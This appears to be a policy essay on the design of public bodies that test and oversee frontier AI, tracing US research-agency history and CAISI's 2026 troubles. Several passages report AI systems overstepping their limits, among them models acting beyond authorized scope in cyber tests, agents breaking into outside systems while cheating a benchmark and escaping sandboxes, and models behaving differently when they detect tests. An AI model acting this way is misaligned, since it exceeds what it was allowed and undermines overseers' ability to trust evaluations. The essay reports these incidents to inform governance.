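# Public institutions for evaluating and overseeing frontier AI: their design and the distribution of responsibility

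## What a public body for frontier AI can be asked to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, search for flaws in computer systems and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The few companies that train them, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also do most of the testing that informs the decision to release a model, but governments have begun to do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISSI by November 2026. Neither can order a company to change a model. Whether public bodies should do more, and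 who would then be responsible for a failure, are open questions.

Frontier AI is hard to define because the frontier keeps moving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), uses training compute, which is easier to measure. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can usually work out in advance whether it will cross the compute threshold. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers now also improve models by letting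 them compute for longer when people use them, and California's total doesn't count that computing.

### One model, from first test to release

Developers collect data, train a base model on it, refine the model, combine it with other software, deploy it and monitor it. While refining the model, they alternate between adjusting it and testing it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. Benchmarks are evaluations that use a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave.

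On 7 August 2026, after evaluating its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The "critical" label comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of capability to safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The company explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

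OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, also covers evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Before release, UK AISI ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. It looked for unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra carried on after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds. UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have acted this way partly because it suspected the exercise was a simulation.

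OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On the published record, the release decision stayed with the company. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests that put Astra over it, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Later that month, it dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay well enough within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

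A public body that examines a model only at release misses risks that arise before and after. Companies use unreleased models internally, where the models may already do damage. After release, developers keep changing a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

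### Knowledge, checking and command

People who call for a public body for AI may want it to do any of three jobs. One is to produce knowledge through research and better test methods. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). A company can use such guidance without giving officials access to its models.

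A public body can also be asked to check a developer's claims, which requires access. If a company says its filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, someone has to try to get such requests past it, and may also need to read the company's internal records of earlier failures. Ordering changes requires legal authority as well as access, so that the company has to repair the filter when an official tells it to.

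Oversight requires some means of changing a developer's conduct as well as checking it, so evaluation alone is not oversight. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but no federal agency or developer has a legal duty to act on what they find.

Giving one office several jobs also has a drawback. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. She proposes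 having federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision.

### The range of powers

A legislature could give such a body any of the following powers, which run roughly from weak to strong.

| Power | What the body may do | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Issue guidance and recommendations | Ignore them |
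| Test by consent | Examine a model that the developer hands over | Refuse, or limit what testers see |
| Publish | Put its findings before the public | Dispute them and carry on |
| Demand information | Order the developer to produce records, test results or incident reports | Run the model as it sees fit |
| Require correction | Order the developer to remove a fault | Choose the remedy, or contest the order |
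| License | Withhold the approval that training or release requires | Apply again, or appeal |
| Stop | Order a halt to training or use | Appeal |

Most government testing depends on the developer's consent. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. Companies can also withhold their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

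A public body needs secure authority to publish, even though publication seems like a mild power. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

California's SB 53 mainly requires information. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The Act also gives the state some power of correction, since a developer must comply with its framework and faces civil penalties for violations, but the developer writes the commitments in that framework itself.

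The American position on the strongest powers is odd. A clause in Executive Order 14409 provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department and seems to have tested the technology days earlier, had little influence on the outcome.

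### Three senses of "shared"

A shared body can serve several companies, several agencies of one government, or several countries. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The TRAINS Taskforce serves several agencies by bringing evaluators from across the US government into CAISI's work on national security. The *International AI Safety Report*, which serves several countries, has an advisory panel drawn from many governments and a secretariat inside UK AISI, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

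An existing body may be shared in one sense but not another. The international panel advises on a review of the science but does not test models. UK AISI tests models from several companies, most of them American, but only for one government, and it shares research with CAISI under a memorandum of understanding. A proposal for "a shared institute" is hard to judge until its backers specify who would share it.

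### The case for testing collectively

Suppose a reliable test for some dangerous capability costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The test would be worth $20 million to them together, but no company gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to do so. More generally, *n* companies are better off with a test that costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of them whenever *nv* is greater than *c*, but a company acting alone will pay only if *v* is greater than *c*. Economists call such a test a public good because one company's use of it doesn't limit another's, and once the method is public, nobody can easily keep others from using it.

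The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties. A company will therefore tend to underestimate what a test is worth, because it leaves out the benefit to others. Competition also discourages testing, because a company that delays a release to test more may lose customers to one that does not.

The argument applies better to methods than to test questions. Questions that circulate can end up in a model's training data, which makes its scores much less meaningful. A public body would therefore have to publish its methods but keep some of its tests confidential, which favors an institution with secure premises over a research fund. It could also compare developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that without shared assessment, safety practices are hard to compare across companies, and a risk common to all of them may go unnoticed until something fails.

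Developers also know far more than anyone else about their models: what went into the training data, what safety problems arose, and what internal tests found. They keep much of this private, which may be justified (to protect trade secrets or security, for example) or may not be. A public examiner under a duty of confidentiality could see what a company will not publish. The government, in turn, knows things that companies do not. Information about how a hostile state would attack a power grid, or which details of a weapon matter most, is often classified, and a company cannot easily build a good test for dangers it is not allowed to read about. This is one reason CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

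One objection to all this is that the companies have the expertise and the models. Brundage and colleagues, who want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision, argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, adapt to new kinds of model and get sustained access to proprietary material. The funding gap is certainly large, since CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, while developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions.

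The British experience weakens the objection on expertise. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and Transformer found that the published documentation for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. This suggests that a government can get expertise by paying for it. The point about access still holds, because a larger budget doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model.

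Public and private testers are also both limited by the quality of the tests available. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers do not yet know how to test even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems grow more complex. Models also increasingly recognise tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card appeared in November 2026, showed more signs of this than its predecessor. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. This seems to me a reason for both laboratories and ministries to put knowledge before commands, since sound commands depend on sound tests.

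### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test or in training reached outside systems without authorization. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and how Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organizations. The developers then asked for outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, nearly the same access as its employees and waived its right to block their reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,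 judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. Both companies had also joined a voluntary White House accord on outside auditing in September. By December, members of Congress were circulating proposals for continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

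With more parties involved, "responsibility" needs to be separated into three duties. Task responsibility is the duty to see that a particular thing gets done, such as sealing a test environment before an agent runs in it. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes liability for AI as unsettled, partly because outsiders can seldom trace a harm to one design choice and partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users may all have contributed to it.

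## What the founders of US research agencies decided

Who runs a public body, who funds it and who can dismiss its head partly determine how much of this responsibility it can carry. American politicians and scientists argued over these questions when they set up four bodies to serve new fields of science and technology: the National Bureau of Standards (1901), the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, or NACA (1915), the Office of Scientific Research and Development, or OSRD (1941), and the National Science Foundation, or NSF (1950). Several current proposals for AI borrow from this history.

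### Four foundings

The Bureau of Standards grew out of commercial problems with measurement. According to NIST, the young electrical industry needed measuring instruments and often ended up in court for lack of agreed standards, and American instruments had to be sent abroad for calibration. (The bureau is now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, and CAISI is part of it.) Some people disliked the federal government imposing standards on industry. In *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901), Congress turned a small office of weights and measures into a bureau that would keep the national standards and solve problems connected with them. The bureau could calibrate a company's instruments but could not make the company use them. Its work soon outgrew the statute, and by 1914, according to NIST's official history, *Founding the National Bureau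 of Standards*, it virtually had to rewrite the list of functions Congress had given it.

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, when the United States had fallen behind Europe in aviation. It gave the committee $5,000 a year and told it to direct the scientific study of flight. The President appointed its twelve members, who served without pay, and the committee later built laboratories. When the growth of civil flying created a need for safety rules, Congress gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Secretary responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy and setting traffic rules. NACA continued its research and had no say in whether a particular aircraft could fly.

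OSRD began as a smaller wartime research committee, which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940 and paid for from his emergency funds. A year later he expanded it into an office with its own budget. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who was president of the Carnegie Institution, headed both. He paid scientists to work at their own institutions. By the end of the Second World War, OSRD had spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 universities and nonprofits, according to *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2025). The work led to the tactical use of radar, the production of penicillin and the atomic bomb. The spending was concentrated in a few places, and the four largest contractors were MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia.

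| | Bureau of Standards | NACA | OSRD | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Lawsuits and foreign calibration | Europe's lead in aviation | War | The coming end of wartime research funding |
| Head | Director | Twelve-member committee | Director | Director and 24-member board |
| Early money | About $40,000 in the first year | $5,000 a year | Nearly $500 million over the war | $225,000 for fiscal 1951 |
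| Tie to industry | Calibrated companies' instruments | Did research that manufacturers could use | Hired companies as contractors | Slight; most money went to universities |
| Main powers | Keep standards and test against them | Direct and conduct research | Sign research contracts | Award grants and fellowships |
| Answered to | Treasury, then Commerce and Labor from 1903 | President | President | President, with an annual report to Congress |

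None of the four could order a company to change a product.

### Bush against Kilgore

The NSF took five years to create, mostly because its backers could not agree on who should control it. Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, had begun introducing bills for a federal science office in 1942. According to *The National Science Foundation*, a short history by Mazuzan, the NSF's historian, Kilgore wanted the office to support applied as well as basic research, include the social sciences, spread its money across the country and answer to political authority.

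Bush agreed with Senator Kilgore that federal support should outlast the war, but disagreed with nearly everything else he proposed. He sent Kilgore a 12-page letter complaining that the 1943 bill put military preparedness ahead of science's real aim of increasing human knowledge. He then maneuvered to have Roosevelt ask him for a report on the subject, partly to counter Kilgore.

In July 1945, *Science: The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) proposed a National Research Foundation with nine unpaid Members. The President would choose them for four-year terms from people who held no other government post and represented no special interest. The Members would elect their own chairman and appoint the director. Bush, who had chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, wrote that its successful pattern had shaped his proposals for appointing the Members and defining their responsibilities.

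He also set out five "fundamentals" (NSF 2023, a reissue of the full text). Funding had to be stable over several years. The people in charge had to understand research. The agency should pay outside organizations and, unlike NACA, run no laboratories itself. Universities should keep control of their own staff, policy and methods. The agency should answer to the President and Congress, with the usual audits and reports. He wanted it to be separate from any department with operations to run, because such departments are under constant pressure to show tangible results, and research suffers.

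The plan's rules on conflicts of interest caused trouble later. Bush thought the best scientists would refuse to serve if they had to give up their jobs, so he asked Congress to relax the laws against dual interests. A Member could hold a private job as long as he wasn't paid by a profit-making institution that received money from the part of the foundation he worked with. The restriction didn't cover universities, which would receive most of the grants.

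Without consulting Kilgore, Bush arranged for Senator Warren Magnuson to introduce a bill that OSRD staff had drafted based on the report. Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced a rival bill the following Monday. Over the next few years the two camps fought about patents, the social sciences, the geographical spread of grants, the balance between basic and applied research, and above all control.

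Both sides said they wanted accountability. Bush had written that the agency should be "fully responsible to the President and through him to the Congress". But under his plan, a President who disliked how the agency was spending money would have to wait for its Members' terms to expire and hope that the new ones chose a different director. Kilgore and his allies wanted the President to appoint the director. The historian Jessica Wang, whose work JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* summarizes, found that liberal and left-wing scientists also favored presidential control because they wanted democratic politics, not a scientific elite, to set the agency's goals.

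### The veto and the compromise

In 1947 Congress passed a bill, S. 526, that broadly followed Bush's proposal. It gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members to form an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. The foundation would also have divisions below the executive committee, each with its own committee that could exercise the division's powers.

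President Truman refused to sign it on 6 August 1947. His message, which the Truman Library (1947) reproduces, rests on several separate objections.

Truman's main objection to the bill was constitutional. The President has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and Truman argued that he could not do so through officials he could not effectively hold to account. The bill placed two layers of part-time boards between him and the foundation's director. It also made the director chairman of a committee for coordinating research across the government, and Truman considered that coordination the President's job. He wrote that the resulting foundation would be "divorced from control by the people".

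Truman also saw a conflict of interest, because most members would work for institutions that could receive grants, and the members would decide who got them. He thought this would cause suspicion of favoritism however honest the members were, and that it was unfair to both them and the applicants. He also thought the structure was too complicated to work. He was happy to have eminent scientists advise part-time, but wanted full-time officials to make the decisions.

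Witnesses from Truman's Bureau of the Budget had already told congressional committees what he would accept, but Congress took nearly three more years to pass a law he would sign. That law, the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* (1950), kept a large board but changed who controlled the director.

| | Bush's plan, 1945 | Vetoed bill, 1947 | Act of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Nine members, whom the President selects | 24 members, whom the President appoints with Senate consent | 24 members, whom the President appoints with Senate consent |
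| Who appoints the director | The board | Normally the board's executive committee | The President, with Senate consent, after the board has had a chance to recommend |
| Who controls grants | The board, with advice from its divisions | The board, through its committee | The director proposes and the board must approve |

The President could also remove the director before the end of the six-year term. Truman said in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Creating the National Science Foundation* (1950) that the new law had met his objections.

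The Act had met the constitutional objection, but the conflict of interest looks less settled. The director could not award a research contract or a fellowship until the board had reviewed and approved it. Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* (1950) described the first 24 board members as scientists, educators and industrialists, and Mazuzan writes that academic scientists and administrators dominated the board. So people from the institutions that stood to receive grants could still veto them, though they no longer chose the official who proposed them. Both camps got something, since the President controlled the head of the agency and scientists controlled which science it funded. Congress later spelled out the limits of the board's authority. Under the current wording, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 1863*, the board sets the foundation's policies within national policies set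 by the President and Congress.

The agency's early years don't support Bush's fear that presidential control would let politics into the choice of research. Alan Waterman, the first director, built the agency around the belief that scientists knew best how to organize science, and he relied on outside scientists to review proposals. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one agency and a director who was himself from the research world. But it suggests that a President can appoint an agency's head without taking over its technical judgments, at least where the law gives specialists a formal veto. CAISI has no board with such a veto, which is one reason the administration could stop its publications so easily.

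During the long argument over creating the National Science Foundation, other agencies took over research it might have funded. The Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health took over medicine, and the Navy built its own program of university grants. By 1949–50, the commission and the Defense Department accounted for 90% of the federal research budget of about $1 billion. Bush had envisioned a foundation with $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million in its fifth. Congress gave the foundation $225,000 to get started and $3.5 million the year after, although the foundation had asked for close to its legal limit of $15 million for that second year. It received large sums only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

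The NSF's founders waited five years for a statute and lost much of the field they had wanted the agency to cover, but the agency has lasted more than seventy-five years. The US has so far taken the opposite risk with AI. The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute to help carry out an October 2023 executive order, without waiting for Congress to pass a founding statute. In less than two years, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its mission. Creating an agency without a statute lets it start work quickly, but also makes it easy for a new president to redirect it.

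### From the wartime contract to the federally funded center

OSRD's most lasting invention may have been its contract. In ordinary purchasing, the government specifies a product, invites bids and takes the cheapest, but it can't specify the result of research in advance. According to Bush's report, OSRD instead covered a laboratory's actual costs and allowed no profit. Under emergency wartime powers, it could also choose a contractor without competitive bidding, pay in advance, and accept less detailed receipts than the government's accountants normally demanded. The Act of 1950 made several of these freedoms permanent for the NSF, including the exemption from bidding.

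The contract let the government pay for a laboratory and set its purpose while a university or company employed its staff. Most such agreements ended with the project or the war. But the government kept renewing some of them because it did not want to lose the staff, equipment and secret knowledge that the wartime laboratories had assembled. The University of California went on running the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Caltech went on running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, first for the Army and later for NASA. These long relationships led to a legal category, the federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. An FFRDC is an organization outside the civil service that works long-term for a sponsoring agency and has to stay free of commercial interests.

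A center of this kind falls between what Bush and Truman wanted. Its scientists are not officials and have considerable freedom over their methods. The sponsor is an ordinary government department under a presidential appointee, and it can let the contract lapse. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* cites an expert panel which found that the best sponsors decide what research should achieve and leave the laboratory to work out how. This is close to Bush's fourth principle. The same proposal notes that sponsors can lose this balance. The Energy Department tightened its supervision of its centers after complaints about its management, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. Other critics have found that centers take on work outside their original missions and that agencies renew contracts without looking hard enough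 at alternatives.

### Proposals for AI on these models

That proposal's National AI Laboratory would be a new center under the Commerce Department. It would develop ways to measure AI models, test American and foreign models for security problems, and advise on export controls. The main argument for such a center is that it could pay outside the civil service scale. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most government employees can earn, and senior researchers receive five times as much or more. The center would also let people publish. The proposal describes either a prototype with dozens of researchers, at a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or a full laboratory, which it compares to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. To set one up, Commerce would have to show that no existing source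 can meet the need and that the department itself knows enough to judge the center's work. Because of the second condition, the laboratory couldn't replace CAISI, since someone inside the government would still have to understand what the contractor delivers.

Other reformers would enlarge CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would give it 80 to 150 technical staff and $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million in set-up costs. Much of the set-up cost is for security, because some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who stole them would have the model. The center would therefore need a computing facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by a hostile state. The facility would not have to be large. The proposal cites an estimate of 128 to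 512 advanced chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. The director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to send urgent warnings. This proposal is the closest of the current ones to what Truman wanted, with full-time officials in a clear chain of command, but it also leaves the center open to the political pressure that Bush worried about.

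A NIST foundation would be a charity that raises private money for the agency's work. NIST could use the money to repair its buildings, among other things. Langevin (2024) reported in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* that 63% of the research buildings at NIST's two main campuses failed the Commerce Department's standard, with problems including leaking roofs and black mold. The proposed foundation is modeled on the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programs since 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. It could pay for fellowships, prizes and quick evaluations of new AI models.

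Donors to such a foundation may have a stake in the research they fund. The same proposal cites accusations that the National Football League tried to influence who would carry out a brain injury study it was funding through a similar body, and criticism of Coca-Cola's gifts to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. It would ban anonymous gifts and give donors no say over projects, but a donor could still stop giving after an unwelcome result. AI companies and their investors are among the most likely donors to AI research, so a foundation seems better suited to funding buildings and fellowships than tests of particular models.

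In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a much smaller organization, an institute of about fourteen scholars with $12 million a year. It would study how companies and governments behave, for example whether developers' published safety frameworks restrain them, but it would not test models. His precedent is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, its researchers and their associates developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

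Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgments in Vietnam, and that they had great influence with no democratic oversight. He also concedes that others might have produced the same ideas without RAND. Air Force contracts funded early RAND, while his institute would have an endowment that the donor could not take back. The endowment would protect the institute from the kind of reversal the US AI Safety Institute suffered, but it would also make the institute answerable to almost nobody. Truman's objection has less force here because he was talking about public money and government functions, and the institute would have neither.

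### How far the precedents reach

All these proposals assume that AI is similar enough to the older fields for the same kinds of institution to work. Wallsten himself warns against careless analogy, because nuclear strategy involved two main powers that could roughly observe each other's capabilities, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. For bodies that would examine models, AI has to resemble the older fields in some more practical ways.

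Expertise is the easiest of these problems. In 1940, the people who understood radar mostly worked in universities and companies, as AI specialists do now, and Bush reached them by contract. However, many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them and may own shares in those companies, whereas a physicist at MIT was not inspecting something that MIT sold. A government that hired developers to test AI, as OSRD hired industrial laboratories, would be paying companies to examine themselves. UK AISI's record suggests that a government with a large enough budget can hire the people away instead, although it would also need rules about their shareholdings and later employment.

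Developers' ownership of their models is a harder problem. Manufacturers brought instruments to the Bureau of Standards because accurate readings made the instruments more useful, but an AI developer controls access to its model and may lose money if the tests go badly. Trusted test results could become valuable to developers as well. The National AI Laboratory proposal argues that reliable measurement would help American companies export their products. That is plausible for qualities that customers care about, such as whether a medical assistant gives sound advice, but less plausible for dangers to outsiders. A customer gains little from knowing that a model would refuse to help someone else attack a power grid, so the market is unlikely to make a developer submit to that test.

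AI also changes much faster than units of measurement do. Federally funded centers have recently taken about 18 months to go from first announcement to operation, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. If Commerce announced a laboratory tomorrow, the models it was planned for would be obsolete by the time it opened. But testing methods should outlast any one model, and the Bureau of Standards kept operating after its original list of functions became outdated. Governments can also move faster when they choose to. Roosevelt's wartime research committee grew into OSRD within a year, though he had emergency money and wartime powers to bypass the usual rules, and CAISI has so far been given neither.

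The most serious doubt is whether bodies that fund or measure are precedents for bodies that police, and the record suggests they are not. The division of work in aviation is one example, and the NSF is another. The Act of 1950 told the foundation to evaluate other federal agencies' research programs, and the Bureau of the Budget pressed it to do so. Waterman and his board resisted, arguing that the law gave them too little authority over other agencies. Waterman also expected that judging those agencies' work would breed resentment. He turned the duty into one of collecting information and giving advice. The young foundation had good reason not to inspect other research bodies, because it needed their goodwill. An AI institute that depends on developers for access to their models is in much the same position.

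Defenders of a stronger AI institute can reply that Waterman's case shows only that he lacked authority, which a law could supply. The proposal for an enlarged CAISI leans toward this view. It would have the White House study whether the center needs power to demand documents, as the National Transportation Safety Board can, or to require access to models. The safety board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but leaves the rules to others. The Air Commerce Act had the Commerce Department both investigate accidents and write the safety rules, but it left NACA's research outside the department. In both arrangements, a body that produces knowledge leaves enforcement to another office. Congress could therefore use CAISI's measurements to police AI while giving enforcement to a different agency.

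## Independence from industry, from politicians and from a duty to promote

An agency that enforced rules based on CAISI's measurements would need to know that nobody had distorted the measurements. Elected officials or the companies might distort them, and so might the testers if their job included helping the technology succeed.

A body is politically independent if elected officials and their appointees cannot change its findings, suppress them or punish its staff for them, though officials may still set its budget and general aims. It is independent from industry if the companies it examines do not control enough of its staff, information or money to sway its findings. It is independent from promotion if it has no duty to make the technology succeed. A body with such a duty may judge a product too leniently even when no minister or lobbyist has asked it to.

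A body can have one kind of independence without the others. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an industry-led overseer of frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American brokerage firms. Such a body could be independent of politicians but would have very close ties to the companies. By contrast, the National Bureau of Standards in 1953 was more independent of industry than of politicians.

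### The battery powder

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a businessman from Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted mostly of the chemicals in Epsom salts and Glauber's salt. The National Bureau of Standards compared batteries with and without the powder and found no useful difference. Ritchie answered with testimonials from satisfied customers, and members of the Senate's small business committee supported him. In February 1953 the Post Office, which had asked the Bureau for tests, barred him from doing business by mail, but it soon suspended the order.

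Sinclair Weeks, Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, was a manufacturer who thought the government was too hard on small firms. At the end of March he forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks told senators that he was not a scientist, but that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored the verdict of the market.

Scientists protested, and hundreds of the Bureau's employees reportedly threatened to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August Weeks reinstated him permanently. That autumn the committee backed the Bureau, and Astin remained director until 1969.

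Weeks was right that elected officials are entitled to decide how much evidence the government needs before it stops someone from selling a harmless powder. But whether the powder works is a question of fact, and Weeks punished Astin for the Bureau's answer.

No law protected Astin, because the Act of 1901 gave the director no fixed term and set no limit on his removal. He kept his job largely because other scientists knew what the Bureau had found and could check it, since anyone could buy the powder and a battery. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased AI model, and if the government keeps the result secret, they cannot defend it because they do not know it exists.

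### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

When CAISI was first renamed, in 2025, its emphasis shifted from safety to innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Its later name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses the president's preferred term for AI. Changes to its leadership and its right to publish have mattered more than the new names.

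In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and four days later he was removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. A government might reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's models, though it could have kept him away from those tests and left him in charge of the rest. But the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* carries a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the removal stemmed from that feud.

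According to the same report, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models after administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it in June to halt them while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials had already told it to take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

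Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and put the director of NIST in temporary charge. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, quotes a department official as saying that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. The center still had no permanent head in November.

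That month, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* added, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. Critics told AP that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

Nobody has shown that officials altered one of CAISI's results or dismissed someone because of one. In that respect, the evidence of interference is weaker than in the AD-X2 affair. But Astin's Bureau had a permanent director, a large staff and published results that other scientists could unite to defend, and CAISI has lost two of these and never had the third. Some members of Congress from both parties have objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House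 that CAISI's research helps American developers and that the government should allow its publication as far as possible. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary with a narrower complaint, asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### Why a testing body might want to be close to power

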